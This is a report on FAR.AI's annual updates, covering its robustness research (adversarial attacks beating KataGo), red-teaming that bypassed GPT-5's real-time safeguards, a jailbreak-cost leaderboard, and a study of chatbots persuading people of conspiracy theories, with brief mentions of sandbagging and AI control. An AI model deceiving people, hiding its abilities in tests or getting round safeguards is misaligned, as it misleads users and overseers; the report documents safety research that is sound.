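# FAR.AI's annual updates: research, Alignment Workshops and funding needs

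## FAR.AI and its year-end updates

FAR.AI is an American nonprofit that researches the safety of advanced artificial intelligence, holds meetings for other researchers in the field and runs a shared office in Berkeley, California. It began work in July 2022. Since late 2023 it has published updates around the end of each year on its work, its plans and the help it wants. There are four so far: two posts from 2023, a newsletter from December 2024 and another from January 2026. FAR.AI wrote them partly to attract donors and job applicants, and they vary considerably in length and detail.

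### Founding and structure

FAR.AI started as the Fund for Alignment Research. Alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend. The Fund's leaders were Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Scott Emmons and Claudia Shi, all doctoral candidates except Perez. In their launch post, *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research*, they wrote that many academics and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no institution through which to hire them, while many capable people wanted to work on AI safety but had no way to enter the field. The Fund would recruit and train engineers to work on researchers' projects, at first free of charge, a service the founders called "a technical team as a service".

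The Fund was not yet a legal body. It operated under the fiscal sponsorship of a charity called Players Philanthropy Fund, which held its money and took legal responsibility for it. According to a job advertisement, *Operations Manager* (2022), the Fund had the equivalent of six full-time staff and no operations team. The new manager would submit invoices to the sponsor and would work as a contractor, because the sponsorship did not allow the Fund to hire anyone directly. The Fund incorporated as a separate charity in October 2022, according to *We are committed to transparency*, the web page on which FAR.AI publishes its tax returns. Its finances for most of 2022 are therefore in the sponsor's returns.

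By the end of 2023 Gleave was chief executive, Karl Berzins was chief operating officer (he has since become president), and the organisation did most of its research in-house. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023), a general overview it published that December, divides its work into three "pillars": research, FAR.Labs and "field building". FAR.Labs is its shared office, which opened in March 2023 and takes in other organisations and independent researchers as members. Field building means events that introduce machine-learning researchers to safety problems and to each other. These include the Alignment Workshops, a recurring series for researchers about making advanced AI do what people intend.

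### The niche and the bets

FAR.AI argued in 2023 that its research programme fills a gap, because some lines of research are too large for individual academics or independent researchers, yet companies will not take them up. Its two posts that year give different reasons for the companies' reluctance. The overview describes the research as "not aligned with the interests of for-profit organizations", while *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023) calls it "too early-stage" for most of them. A conflict with commercial interests would make the gap permanent, whereas companies could take up early-stage ideas once they had proved themselves, and FAR.AI would have to keep finding new ones. Later events favour the second explanation for at least part of the work, since by 2025 OpenAI was cooperating with FAR.AI on tests of OpenAI's models.

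In this gap, FAR.AI proposed to act somewhat like an investor, backing several early ideas and then putting more people on those that did well. It contrasted this approach with that of safety groups that commit to a single idea. Some of the ideas should fail under this approach, but none of the four year-end documents names a line of research that FAR.AI tried and abandoned, although the subjects clearly changed between 2023 and 2025.

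Of FAR.AI's three bets in 2023, robustness had the most ambitious programme. Robustness is how well an AI system keeps working as intended under adversarial attacks, which are inputs or strategies built to make it fail. FAR.AI's standard example was KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but loses to opponents who exploit a particular blind spot. In its research post, FAR.AI compared AI development with civil engineering. A bridge designer estimates the stress on each component, adds a safety margin and picks materials to suit, whereas an AI developer trains a system and then tests where it breaks. FAR.AI wanted an equivalent of the stress calculation, so that a developer could work out in advance how much adversarial training (practice against attacks) a system needed for a given use.

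FAR.AI's value alignment research looked for ways a system could learn what people want from fewer examples. Developers commonly train a model with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a numerical score. Nobody can write such a rule by hand for realistic situations, so the system has to learn it from human feedback. FAR.AI's model evaluation research covered methods for testing whether a model is safe, either by observing its behaviour or by interpreting the computations in its network. Behavioural tests are easier to run but do not explain why a failure happens.

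The later newsletters often use two more terms that don't appear in the 2023 posts. Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, for instance with a chemical weapon. Red-teaming is testing a system by trying to make it misbehave, so that its developer can fix the problems found. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), the third-quarter newsletter, reports that FAR.AI's staff red-teamed OpenAI's GPT-5 and got past every safeguard that operates in real time, and that OpenAI mitigated the weakness before releasing the model. In the older vocabulary, a red team mounts adversarial attacks to find out how robust the safeguards are.

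### The documents in order

The research post came first, on 20 November 2023. It is written for readers who are comfortable with machine-learning papers, and it names the person in charge of most projects. It also describes work that had barely begun, which readers could follow up on a year later. Gleave, Niki Howe and others were looking for scaling laws for robustness, which are regular relations between a language model's size and its resistance to attack. They hoped eventually to predict how much computation it would take to find an input that a given model gets wrong.

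The overview followed on 1 December 2023, for a broader audience of donors, job applicants and possible members of FAR.Labs. It covers all three pillars, breaks the staff down by team and compares the hiring FAR.AI could already afford with the hiring it wanted to do. On 4 December Gleave posted both pieces on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI safety. The overview appeared there as *What's new at FAR AI* (2023).

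*AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) was FAR.AI's only year-end update for 2024. Headed "FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review", it was also the first issue of the organisation's newsletter. Gleave's opening letter dates from December, since it wishes readers a happy holiday season and mentions a meeting of government AI safety institutes in San Francisco "last month". Short items follow on the year's Alignment Workshops in Vienna and the Bay Area, four pieces of research, and seminars and visitors at FAR.Labs. The issue ends with vacancies and a request for donations. Some of the achievements in the letter are only loosely FAR.AI's. The Safe AI Forum, a separate team, organised that year's two International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brought together scientists from China and the West. FAR.AI was the team's fiscal sponsor, and had itself been a sponsored project two years earlier.

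*From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI's newsletter for the last quarter of 2025, is the closest thing to a review of that year. It has no printed date, but Gleave refers to NeurIPS, the main machine learning conference, held in December, as "last month" and expects a new fellowship programme to open in late January, so FAR.AI must have sent it in January 2026. The main news is a contract with the European Commission to assess whether AI models add to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The newsletter also covers AI persuasion, deception, and sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. It reports on two events, an Alignment Workshop in San Diego and a workshop for journalists.

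This is a quarterly letter, not a full annual review. Gleave opens with thoughts on 2025 as a whole, chiefly that policymakers had stopped treating the dangers as abstract, but the news is mostly from the last three months. The letter mentions the Singapore Alignment Workshop, held earlier in the year, with one word in parentheses, and the red-teaming of GPT-5 in a subordinate clause. For a picture of the whole year, a reader also needs the third-quarter letter and *Building Bridges* (2025), the second-quarter letter. *Building Bridges* appears to be the first of the quarterly letters, so there seems to have been none for January to March 2025.

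Neither newsletter seems to have reached the forums. A copy of *FAR AI*, the EA Forum's page for posts about the organisation, saved in February 2026, lists no annual update later than the two from December 2023. This is good but not conclusive evidence, because the page includes only posts that somebody has tagged. On LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum, FAR.AI's researchers kept posting about individual papers into 2025, but no year-end update from after 2023 has turned up.

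There was also no account of 2026 by early December that year. The latest newsletter appears to be *The Deception Problem* (2026), which covers January to March. The last year-end letter came out in January, so the lack of one for 2026 so far means little.

### From forum post to newsletter

Moving the updates from the forums to a mailing list changed who read them and meant that readers could no longer reply in public. On the EA Forum, anyone with an account could question a figure, and Gleave's answer would have stayed beside the question. Newsletter readers can write to FAR.AI, but other readers see neither the question nor the reply. However, neither the overview nor the research post had received any comments, though readers' votes gave them 68 and 14 points respectively.

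The tone also changed. The 2023 posts argue for a research strategy, with reasons a sceptic could dispute, while the newsletters address people who already support FAR.AI. The sign-up page, *Join the FAR.AI Newsletter*, offers research summaries and a community to join, and in the 2024 letter Gleave thanks supporters for making the year's milestones possible.

The loss of detail is easier to see side by side.

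| | 2023 posts | *AI Safety as a Global Public Good* | *From Discovery to Deployment* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders of research projects | Named for most projects | None named | One, in connection with a video |
| Unfinished research | Several projects, with the questions behind them | Almost none | Honesty training for open models; the Commission contract |
| Staff | Breakdown by team | Two new colleagues | Seven new colleagues, no total |
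| Number of papers | Total since founding | Total for the year | No total |
| Use of FAR.Labs | Number of members | Visitor-days | No figure |
| Events ahead | One, in the forum copy | None specified | Four, three with exact dates |
| Public comments | Possible on the forum copies | Not possible | Not possible |

The year-end documents alone don't provide a continuous series for the number of papers or the use of the office, because the measures change from one year to the next and some are dropped. The newsletters, however, come out several times a year, so readers learned of the GPT-5 tests within months. They also link to recorded talks and to demonstrations that a layperson can try. They give dates for coming events, so outsiders can check afterwards whether FAR.AI held them. But FAR.AI now rarely explains in its updates why it chose one project over another.

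### The workshop that had not happened yet

Even the fuller 2023 documents need some care with dates. The overview on FAR.AI's website is dated 1 December 2023, but in it FAR.AI reports that it "hosted" an Alignment Workshop in New Orleans in December for over 140 researchers. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023*, FAR.AI's page about the event, lists the dates as 10 and 11 December, so that sentence in the overview must have been written after 1 December.

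In the forum copy, posted on 4 December, Gleave wrote "We will soon be hosting" the workshop. The notes to a podcast that turned forum posts into audio preserve this wording independently of FAR.AI's website. Someone at FAR.AI evidently changed the tense after the event and left the old date in place. A copy of *What’s New at FAR.AI* from December 2024 already has the past tense, so the change came within about a year of the workshop. Other small differences suggest routine editing. "FAR AI" became "FAR.AI", and "SERI MATS", a training programme with desks at FAR.Labs, became "MATS". FAR.AI rebranded its website during 2024, and an editor may have made all these changes then.

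Because of the edit, a figure that was largely a forecast when Gleave first published it now reads as a count on the website. Both copies say FAR.AI had organised events for more than 160 machine-learning researchers. However, the overview counts only two workshops in 2023, and on 4 December the larger one, with about 140 places, was still a week away. Most of the 160 were therefore people FAR.AI expected to attend. The forecast was sound, as 149 people attended in New Orleans.

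## The research the updates report, checked against the papers

FAR.AI reported 13 academic papers between its founding in July 2022 and late 2023. It reported 12 for 2024 in *AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, its *2024 Year in Review*, and gave no total for 2025 in *From Discovery to Deployment*. By these totals, its output rose modestly, from about nine papers a year to 12 in 2024.

A count of papers gives a minor paper the same weight as a major one. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, includes the warning that "activity is not the same as progress". A count also doesn't show how much of the work FAR.AI did. Tony Wang of MIT was the lead author of its best-known paper, on the game of Go, and several of his co-authors were at the University of California, Berkeley. Only four of the nine authors on its recent persuasion study list FAR.AI as an affiliation.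 Preprints also complicate the dates. A study of robustness in language models, one of the highlights of 2024, did not appear at a conference until 2025.

### Go: a successful attack and three failed defences

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it had no access to the numbers inside the network. The researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to stronger ones as it began to win.

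The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The team blocked this with a rule about when KataGo could pass, then trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

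The second adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a setting at which it is much stronger than any human. When KataGo used ten million steps, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary lost to human amateurs, so it had learned to exploit a specific weakness in KataGo rather than to play Go well.

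People can exploit the weakness too. FAR.AI wrote in its 2024 newsletter that "human amateurs" can beat these programs, whereas Wang and colleagues wrote of "human experts". A newsletter reader could easily take "amateurs" to mean casual players, though an expert may well be an amateur in the sense of not playing professionally. The paper's finding about novices is that they can beat the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other players later used the trick against several other programs.

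Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first came from KataGo's developer, who had added examples of the ring positions to the program's training from December 2022. For the second, the team ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo trained against them. For the third, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the older convolutional design caused the vulnerability.

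The first two defences worked well against attacks that the programs had trained on. The team then trained new adversaries against each of the three defended programs. When the defenders used 65,536 search steps per move, these adversaries won 56% of games against the developer's version, 42% against the nine-round version and 78% against the vision transformer. At 512 steps, one new adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computation used to train that version. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the ring trick, which a human beginner can easily learn to avoid.

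FAR.AI's only comment on the outcome in its newsletter was "This year, we try to patch the problem". FAR.AI linked to a fuller account, so it was not hiding the failure, but a donor who read only the newsletter would not have known that all three patches had failed.

Go should be an easy place to achieve robustness, because the programs far surpass humans and an attacker can only make legal moves. Because the defences failed even there, Tseng and colleagues argue that defences will probably be harder still to build for open-ended systems. The defences did make attacks harder. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 steps won only 4% at 4,096, and the team thinks that training against a much larger collection of attacks might yet work. Go programs may also be unusually fragile, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, because they learn by playing against themselves and so may never meet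 the odd positions an attacker would choose. The Go results alone therefore don't show how robust language models are.

### Whether larger language models are more robust

FAR.AI had begun to look for that evidence by November 2023. In *2023 Alignment Research Updates* it asked whether robustness would catch up with capability as models grew, stay a fixed distance behind or fall further back. A year later it asked newsletter readers a similar question, "Will scaling compute improve robustness like it has capabilities?", and linked to the answer without stating it.

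*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports that size alone does not reliably make a model more resistant to attack. The team first posted the paper in July 2024 and added experiments before its publication in 2025. They tested two families of openly available models, the largest about a thousand times the size of the smallest. Six tasks involved sorting text into two classes, such as spam and legitimate email, and a seventh tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests. The researchers altered the inputs with three automated attacks and measured how often a model that had been right before an attack was wrong after it.

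On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, a model more than 50 times the size of another was easier to fool. On a task comparing word lengths, size made no visible difference.

Adversarial training helped much more consistently. On several tasks, five rounds of it cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation, because each example takes more to process. They were also more robust when the attack changed slightly, though no model was reliably robust when it changed a lot.

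The study also compares the computation a developer uses for adversarial training (*D*) with the computation an attacker then needs to succeed 2% of the time (*A*). Howe and colleagues found that *A* grows roughly in proportion to *D* raised to a power *s*, with *s* below 1 for every model size they studied. Doubling *D* therefore less than doubles *A*, so for a model of fixed size the attacker has the advantage.

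Larger models shift the balance toward the defender, because the attacker needs more compute to match a given amount used for defence. If this trend continued far enough, defenders would eventually have the advantage. But that extrapolates from models of at most 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), most of them doing simple classification tasks. The tests also used a single kind of defence, while companies protect their products with several layers at once.

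This is a good record compared with FAR.AI's 2023 plans. FAR.AI measured whether larger models learn from fewer attack examples, as it had hoped to. It had also hoped to predict how much computation an attack would need. Howe and colleagues can do this for the settings they tested, but not yet for an arbitrary model.

### Persuading people of conspiracy theories

In *From Discovery to Deployment*, FAR.AI reported a study with "nearly 3,000 participants" in which GPT-4o was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it. The latest version of the paper, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), covers 3,996 Americans in four experiments. FAR.AI must have meant the first three, which all used GPT-4o and together had 2,724 participants.

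Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In most of the experiments, the chatbot was allowed to invent evidence. After the conversation, which typically took five to ten minutes, participants rated their belief again. Anyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory then talked to another chatbot, which corrected the false claims.

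Costello and colleagues found these average changes in belief, in points:

| Chatbot | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard version | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The first two rows support FAR.AI's main claim, since the differences between the two directions are too small to distinguish from chance. They also show that OpenAI's safeguards at the time did almost nothing to stop this kind of persuasion. However, the truth had an advantage that doesn't show in the averages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. The corrections also left people less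 convinced of the theory than they had been at the start.

FAR.AI called it striking that trust in AI rose more after a conversation with the conspiratorial chatbot. The gap was small. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by 0.52 points in one group and 0.37 in the other, and in the second experiment the difference wasn't statistically significant at the usual threshold. The revised paper is also inconsistent about which chatbot raised trust more. In the abstract, it is the conspiratorial one, but in a sentence on the pooled results of all four experiments, it is the other.

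FAR.AI also told readers that there was "an easy way to shift the balance towards truth", which was to instruct the chatbot to use only accurate information. This cut the conspiratorial effect by about two thirds. One reason was that GPT-4o failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of those conversations, and often ended up arguing against it. But the instruction protects people only if whoever controls the chatbot wants to include it. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o could mislead people with true statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

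The fourth experiment, which came after the newsletter's account, is more encouraging about what a developer can do. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote a theory, the model usually argued against it instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points. All these results are for people who were initially undecided. The researchers measured belief right after the conversations, so the results don't show how long a new belief would last.

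### Testing companies' safeguards

The tests of commercial models are harder to check from outside, because FAR.AI often withholds details while the developer fixes the flaws. GPT-5 is the main example from 2025. In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI judged GPT-5's protections against CBRN misuse stronger than those of OpenAI's earlier model o3, although its testers had bypassed all the real-time protections before OpenAI fixed the flaw.

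OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document released with the model, explains why these protections mattered. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI also ran its own test with known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In each category, at least 99.5% of the reasoning version's answers were safe, about the same as for o3.

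That comparison with o3 is less favourable than FAR.AI's, but OpenAI's figures cover subjects such as violence, hate and non-violent crime, while FAR.AI tested the special protections for CBRN. A model can also score almost perfectly against known attacks and still be beaten by a skilled team looking for new ones, as the defended Go programs were.

Fixes may not carry over to a developer's next model. After FAR.AI showed Google, OpenAI and Anthropic that their models would try to persuade people on topics such as radicalisation, newer versions tried far less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the improved models, but its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, argued for conspiracy theories in 88% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues told it to. This shows how narrow such a fix can be, though it doesn't prove that Google's fix was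 lost, because conspiracy theories are a milder subject than radicalisation.

In July 2026 FAR.AI began to compare companies publicly. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports a test of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker with its tools to find a "universal jailbreak", one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a given field. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost over $14,000. It did find them for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, at an estimated cost of less than $300 for each model and as little as $24 for Grok in the field of cyberattacks.

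FAR.AI also published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Every defence needed to meet it is already in use at some developer. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health", because the tests covered a selection of known techniques and an expert could find more.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two top-ranked developers, had both worked with FAR.AI on their safeguards in 2025. This may mean that outside testing improves a product, but FAR.AI was also ranking companies it had helped, and it has an interest in showing that the help worked. Publishing the standard reduces this problem somewhat, because other testers can apply it.

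Gleave has become more hopeful about safeguards. Until recently he had been "fairly bearish" about defences against people who want to use AI to do as much harm as possible, according to *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard. The host links the change to developments such as the rise of reasoning models.

### How the agenda changed

Much of FAR.AI's 2023 research post was about value learning and interpretability. One team trained a model to summarise text with only 100 samples of human feedback. Another developed the "tuned lens", which shows what a language model would predict at each stage of its computation. By December 2024, none of the four highlights was about value learning, and only one was about interpretability, on how a network plans its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban. All four main research items in the third-quarter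 2025 letter dealt with misuse. The next letter began with CBRN risk, followed by persuasion, deception and sandbagging.

The CBRN item was the European Commission contract, a year's work that also includes testing whether proposed safeguards are effective. FAR.AI explained in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) that the work is meant to help the Commission's AI Office apply the EU's AI Act. SecureBio (2026), one of FAR.AI's partners, confirms the award and describes a consortium led by FAR.AI that also includes SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights.

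FAR.AI's stated strategy of backing several ideas and expanding the successful ones partly explains this change. The work on safeguards grew out of the robustness research, and some of the same people did it. Pelrine, who beat KataGo by hand, is the second author of the persuasion paper. In 2023 FAR.AI was already asking whether superhuman systems would be vulnerable to jailbreaks. But it mainly expanded its successful search for flaws rather than its unsuccessful search for a robust Go program. The strategy doesn't explain why value learning faded, since FAR.AI reported good results from that work in 2023 and never announced that it had failed.

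New risks better explain the timing. Gleave wrote in January 2026 that people had used language models in 2025 for terrorist planning and state-sponsored cyberattacks, and OpenAI's precautions with GPT-5 show that developers were worried too. Funders are a weaker explanation, at least for the start of the shift, because in autumn 2025 FAR.AI was still asking for money for red-teaming and CBRN defences, which it said its existing donors did not cover. The Commission contract came later, though it now commits FAR.AI to the subject regardless of what its researchers would otherwise have chosen.

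## Alignment Workshops and FAR.Labs: what the counts show

FAR.AI's updates describe two of its three pillars, events and the shared office, mainly by counting the people involved. Both give outsiders much less to examine than the third, research, which produces papers anyone can read and dispute.

### What happens at an Alignment Workshop

An Alignment Workshop brings together researchers from AI companies, universities, governments and nonprofits for a day or two. According to *What's New at FAR.AI*, FAR.AI wanted to introduce machine-learning researchers to safety work and possible collaborators, and to keep them involved afterwards. The workshops were therefore meant to enlarge the field as well as serve people already in it.

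Attendance is by invitation. People who want to attend fill in the *FAR.AI Events Expression of Interest Form*, which has questions about their research, their goals for the event and whether they already work on AI safety. FAR.AI warns them not to expect a reply. Lim (2026), in *My First AI Safety Workshop*, estimates that FAR.AI invited roughly 15% of the applicants from one training fellowship to its London workshop in March 2026.

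Talks fill much of the schedule. *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* lists a keynote, 12 presentations and 25 very short "lightning talks" at the New Orleans workshop. In Singapore, speakers gave more than 40 presentations in one day, about half of them five minutes long, according to *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025). Nearly 100 people joined an informal "unconference" the day after the Vienna workshop, according to Tan's *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024). The San Diego programme included a panel of leading funders of alignment research (*San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, 2025).

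Attendees also meet in small groups and one to one. In London they could arrange meetings through an app that listed everyone present. Lim, a newcomer to AI safety with a background in physics and industry, had three or four scheduled meetings a day and joined a discussion group on interpretability. Lim found the conversations more valuable than the talks.

Policy has become a larger part of the series. *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* (2024) describes an evening discussion that was a post-mortem on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that two officials from the EU's AI Office explained a code of practice for AI developers. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that Gleave called for a technical standard that would give better than 99% confidence in a system's safety. As more policymakers attend, the headcount becomes a less accurate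 measure of how many machine-learning researchers FAR.AI has reached.

Five of the eight workshops so far were held alongside one of the three large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Each conference brings thousands of researchers to one city, so someone with only a mild interest in safety can attend a workshop without a separate trip. The London workshop drew over 200 people with no such conference nearby, which suggests that the series can now attract an audience on its own.

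The figures below come from FAR.AI's accounts of the individual workshops and, for the first one, from its list of *Past Events*.

| Workshop | Date | Attendance | Conference nearby | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 27–28 February 2023 | 80 | None | *Past Events* |
| New Orleans | 10–11 December 2023 | 149 | NeurIPS | *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* |
| Vienna | 21 July 2024 | 129 | ICML | Tan |
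| Bay Area (Santa Cruz) | 24–25 October 2024 | 160 | None | *Bay Area Alignment Workshop 2024* |
| Singapore | 23 April 2025 | Over 150 | ICLR | *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| San Diego | 1–2 December 2025 | Over 300 | NeurIPS | *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* |
| London | 2–3 March 2026 | Over 200 | None | *London Alignment Workshop 2026* |
| Seoul | 6 July 2026 | Nearly 200 | ICML | *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* |

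### Attendance and the missing third workshop

Attendance has risen unevenly. In the *FAR.AI 2024 Year in Review*, Gleave described both of that year's workshops as the "largest-ever", but the Vienna workshop was smaller than the one in New Orleans. The San Diego workshop did set a record, as Gleave noted in *AI in 2025* (2025). The yearly totals are 289 for 2024, more than 450 for 2025 and about 400 for 2026. Anyone who came to two workshops is counted twice, and FAR.AI doesn't report how many people returned.

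On 14 January 2026, FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that it planned to expand its Alignment Workshops from two a year to three and reach new regions "including Asia and the Global South". That month's newsletter, *From Discovery to Deployment*, listed London, Seoul and a Bay Area workshop in "Winter 2026".

The London and Seoul workshops took place on the planned dates. In late November, FAR.AI's *Events* page listed no Alignment Workshop for the winter. The next one listed was in San Francisco on 24 and 25 April 2027, presumably the postponed Bay Area workshop. FAR.AI therefore held two workshops in 2026, the same number as in each of the previous two years. Singapore had hosted a workshop in 2025, so Asia was not a new region, and none of the three locations planned for 2026 was in the Global South.

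FAR.AI also ran or co-hosted at least six other, specialised events in 2026, compared with the four that *Past Events* lists for 2025. Two of the six, one on AI policy and one on AI control, drew about 200 people each. AI control is the study of how to limit the harm from an AI system that is trying to get around its safeguards.

The earliest attendance figures are the hardest to reconcile. Besides the total of more than 160 researchers, FAR.AI's 2023 overview gives around 150 participants at two workshops that year. These were probably New Orleans and the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, apparently a much smaller meeting. They can't have been San Francisco and New Orleans, which together would have had about 220 people. Rounding or another small event could explain the remaining difference. "Researchers" was also a loose description, because the New Orleans attendees included people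 from government agencies and nonprofits.

Both totals therefore seem to leave out the San Francisco workshop, which researchers from AI companies and universities organised together. By December 2025 Gleave was telling attendees that "we held the first Alignment Workshop", though by "we" he may have meant those organisers.

Good Ventures, a foundation, lists a grant of $166,500 for the New Orleans workshop, which gives some idea of what the event cost. It made the grant on the recommendation of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety now called Coefficient Giving. The grant comes to about $1,190 for each of the 140 people counted in FAR.AI's overview, or $1,120 for each of the 149 in its later account.

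The full cost was probably higher. FAR.AI's staff produced the event, and some of their pay may have come from separate support that Open Philanthropy recommended in August 2023. Other donors may have contributed, and attendees or their employers may have paid for travel. But some of the grant may have paid for the evening social, which had over 500 guests, at least 350 of whom are not in the attendance figure.

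### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

Unlike the Alignment Workshops, the International Dialogues aim to produce a public statement agreed by the Chinese and Western scientists who attend. FAR.AI ran the first in October 2023 with the Ditchley Foundation and CHAI, an AI research centre at Berkeley. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, convened it with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. The participants called for global action on safety research and governance.

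The Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI then sponsored, hosted the next two with local partners. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists called for "red lines", limits that AI development should not cross. In Venice that September, they called on governments to prepare for AI emergencies.

The statements are public, so outsiders can see what each Dialogue produced. FAR.AI announced on its *News* page on 1 May 2025 that the Forum had become an independent nonprofit, and later Dialogues are therefore not part of FAR.AI's record. The Forum's independence was a success of a kind, because FAR.AI had called itself an "incubator" in 2023.

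### FAR.Labs

FAR.Labs provides its members with desks, meeting rooms and meals. FAR.AI hopes they will also learn from each other and that new organisations will develop faster as a result. At the end of 2023 the office had about 40 members, most of them from four "anchor organizations". FAR.AI was one of the organisations in the building, and its 12 full-time staff made up nearly a third of the members if it counted them all.

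For 2024, FAR.AI reported over 1,000 visitor-days, including those of people on its residency and retreat programmes. If a visitor-day means one person using the office for one day, this is an average of about four visitors per working day, though a few large retreats could account for much of the total. The figure doesn't show whether FAR.Labs grew, because it measures short-term use and the 2023 figure measures membership. FAR.AI also invited selected local researchers to work at FAR.Labs part-time, and it is unclear whether it counted them as visitors.

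The weekly seminar, where researchers present recent work for feedback, is the most open part of FAR.Labs, since FAR.AI streams the talks and publishes many of the recordings. It is evidently well regarded, as the speakers in 2024 included such well-known researchers as Anca Dragan and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Sam Bowman of Anthropic. But FAR.AI doesn't name any project or organisation in its updates that began because its founders shared the office.

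### Effects on the people who came

High attendance shows that many busy people thought a workshop was worth a day or two. But attendance is weak evidence that the field grew, because FAR.AI chooses how many people to invite and many invitees already work on safety.

FAR.AI also uses testimonials as evidence, including in *Support our mission*, its appeal to donors. All three people quoted there have had a role in the workshops. Dragan was on the programme committee for the 2024 Bay Area workshop and gave its opening talk. Brad Knox of the University of Texas at Austin was on the Vienna committee, and Bengio gave the keynote in New Orleans, Singapore and San Diego. The *Events* page adds praise from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, who spoke in Seoul, and from James Fox of Schmidt Sciences, which is one of FAR.AI's main funders. These five have probably been to enough meetings to make useful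 comparisons, but none describes moving into AI safety because of a workshop.

Lim's account has more relevant detail. Two people in London independently recommended that Lim talk to the same researcher, who gave detailed criticism of Lim's project. Another attendee suggested a collaboration. However, Lim had already entered the field through the fellowship, and wrote the account the same month, too early to know whether the collaboration would lead to anything.

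Journalists can't easily fill the gap because, according to the event page for *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026*, everything at the venue was off the record unless a speaker or participant agreed otherwise. The rule may help people speak freely, but it also limits what outsiders can learn about the conversations, where collaborations are most likely to start.

FAR.AI does not appear to have published an attendee survey or a follow-up of collaborations and career changes. Its account of the New Orleans workshop mentions "positive feedback from attendees" without figures. In a useful survey, FAR.AI would ask attendees a year later whether they had begun or increased their work on safety, and whether anyone they met at the workshop had become a co-author, colleague or employer. It would also need a comparison group, because applicants are already interested in safety and might have moved into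 it anyway. FAR.AI could compare applicants it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, or choose among borderline applicants by lottery.

FAR.AI already collects much of the information it would need. On its application form, it asks applicants whether they currently do AI safety research and what most holds them back. It also asks for a link to their Google Scholar profile, where new safety papers and co-authors would appear even if nobody answered a survey.

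## Funding needs and hiring plans, checked against financial records

FAR.AI asked for donations at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, but it gave a dollar figure for its funding gap only once, in a newsletter from autumn 2025. Its tax returns show large surpluses in 2023 and 2024, although donors had restricted most of the money it held at the end of 2024 to particular purposes.

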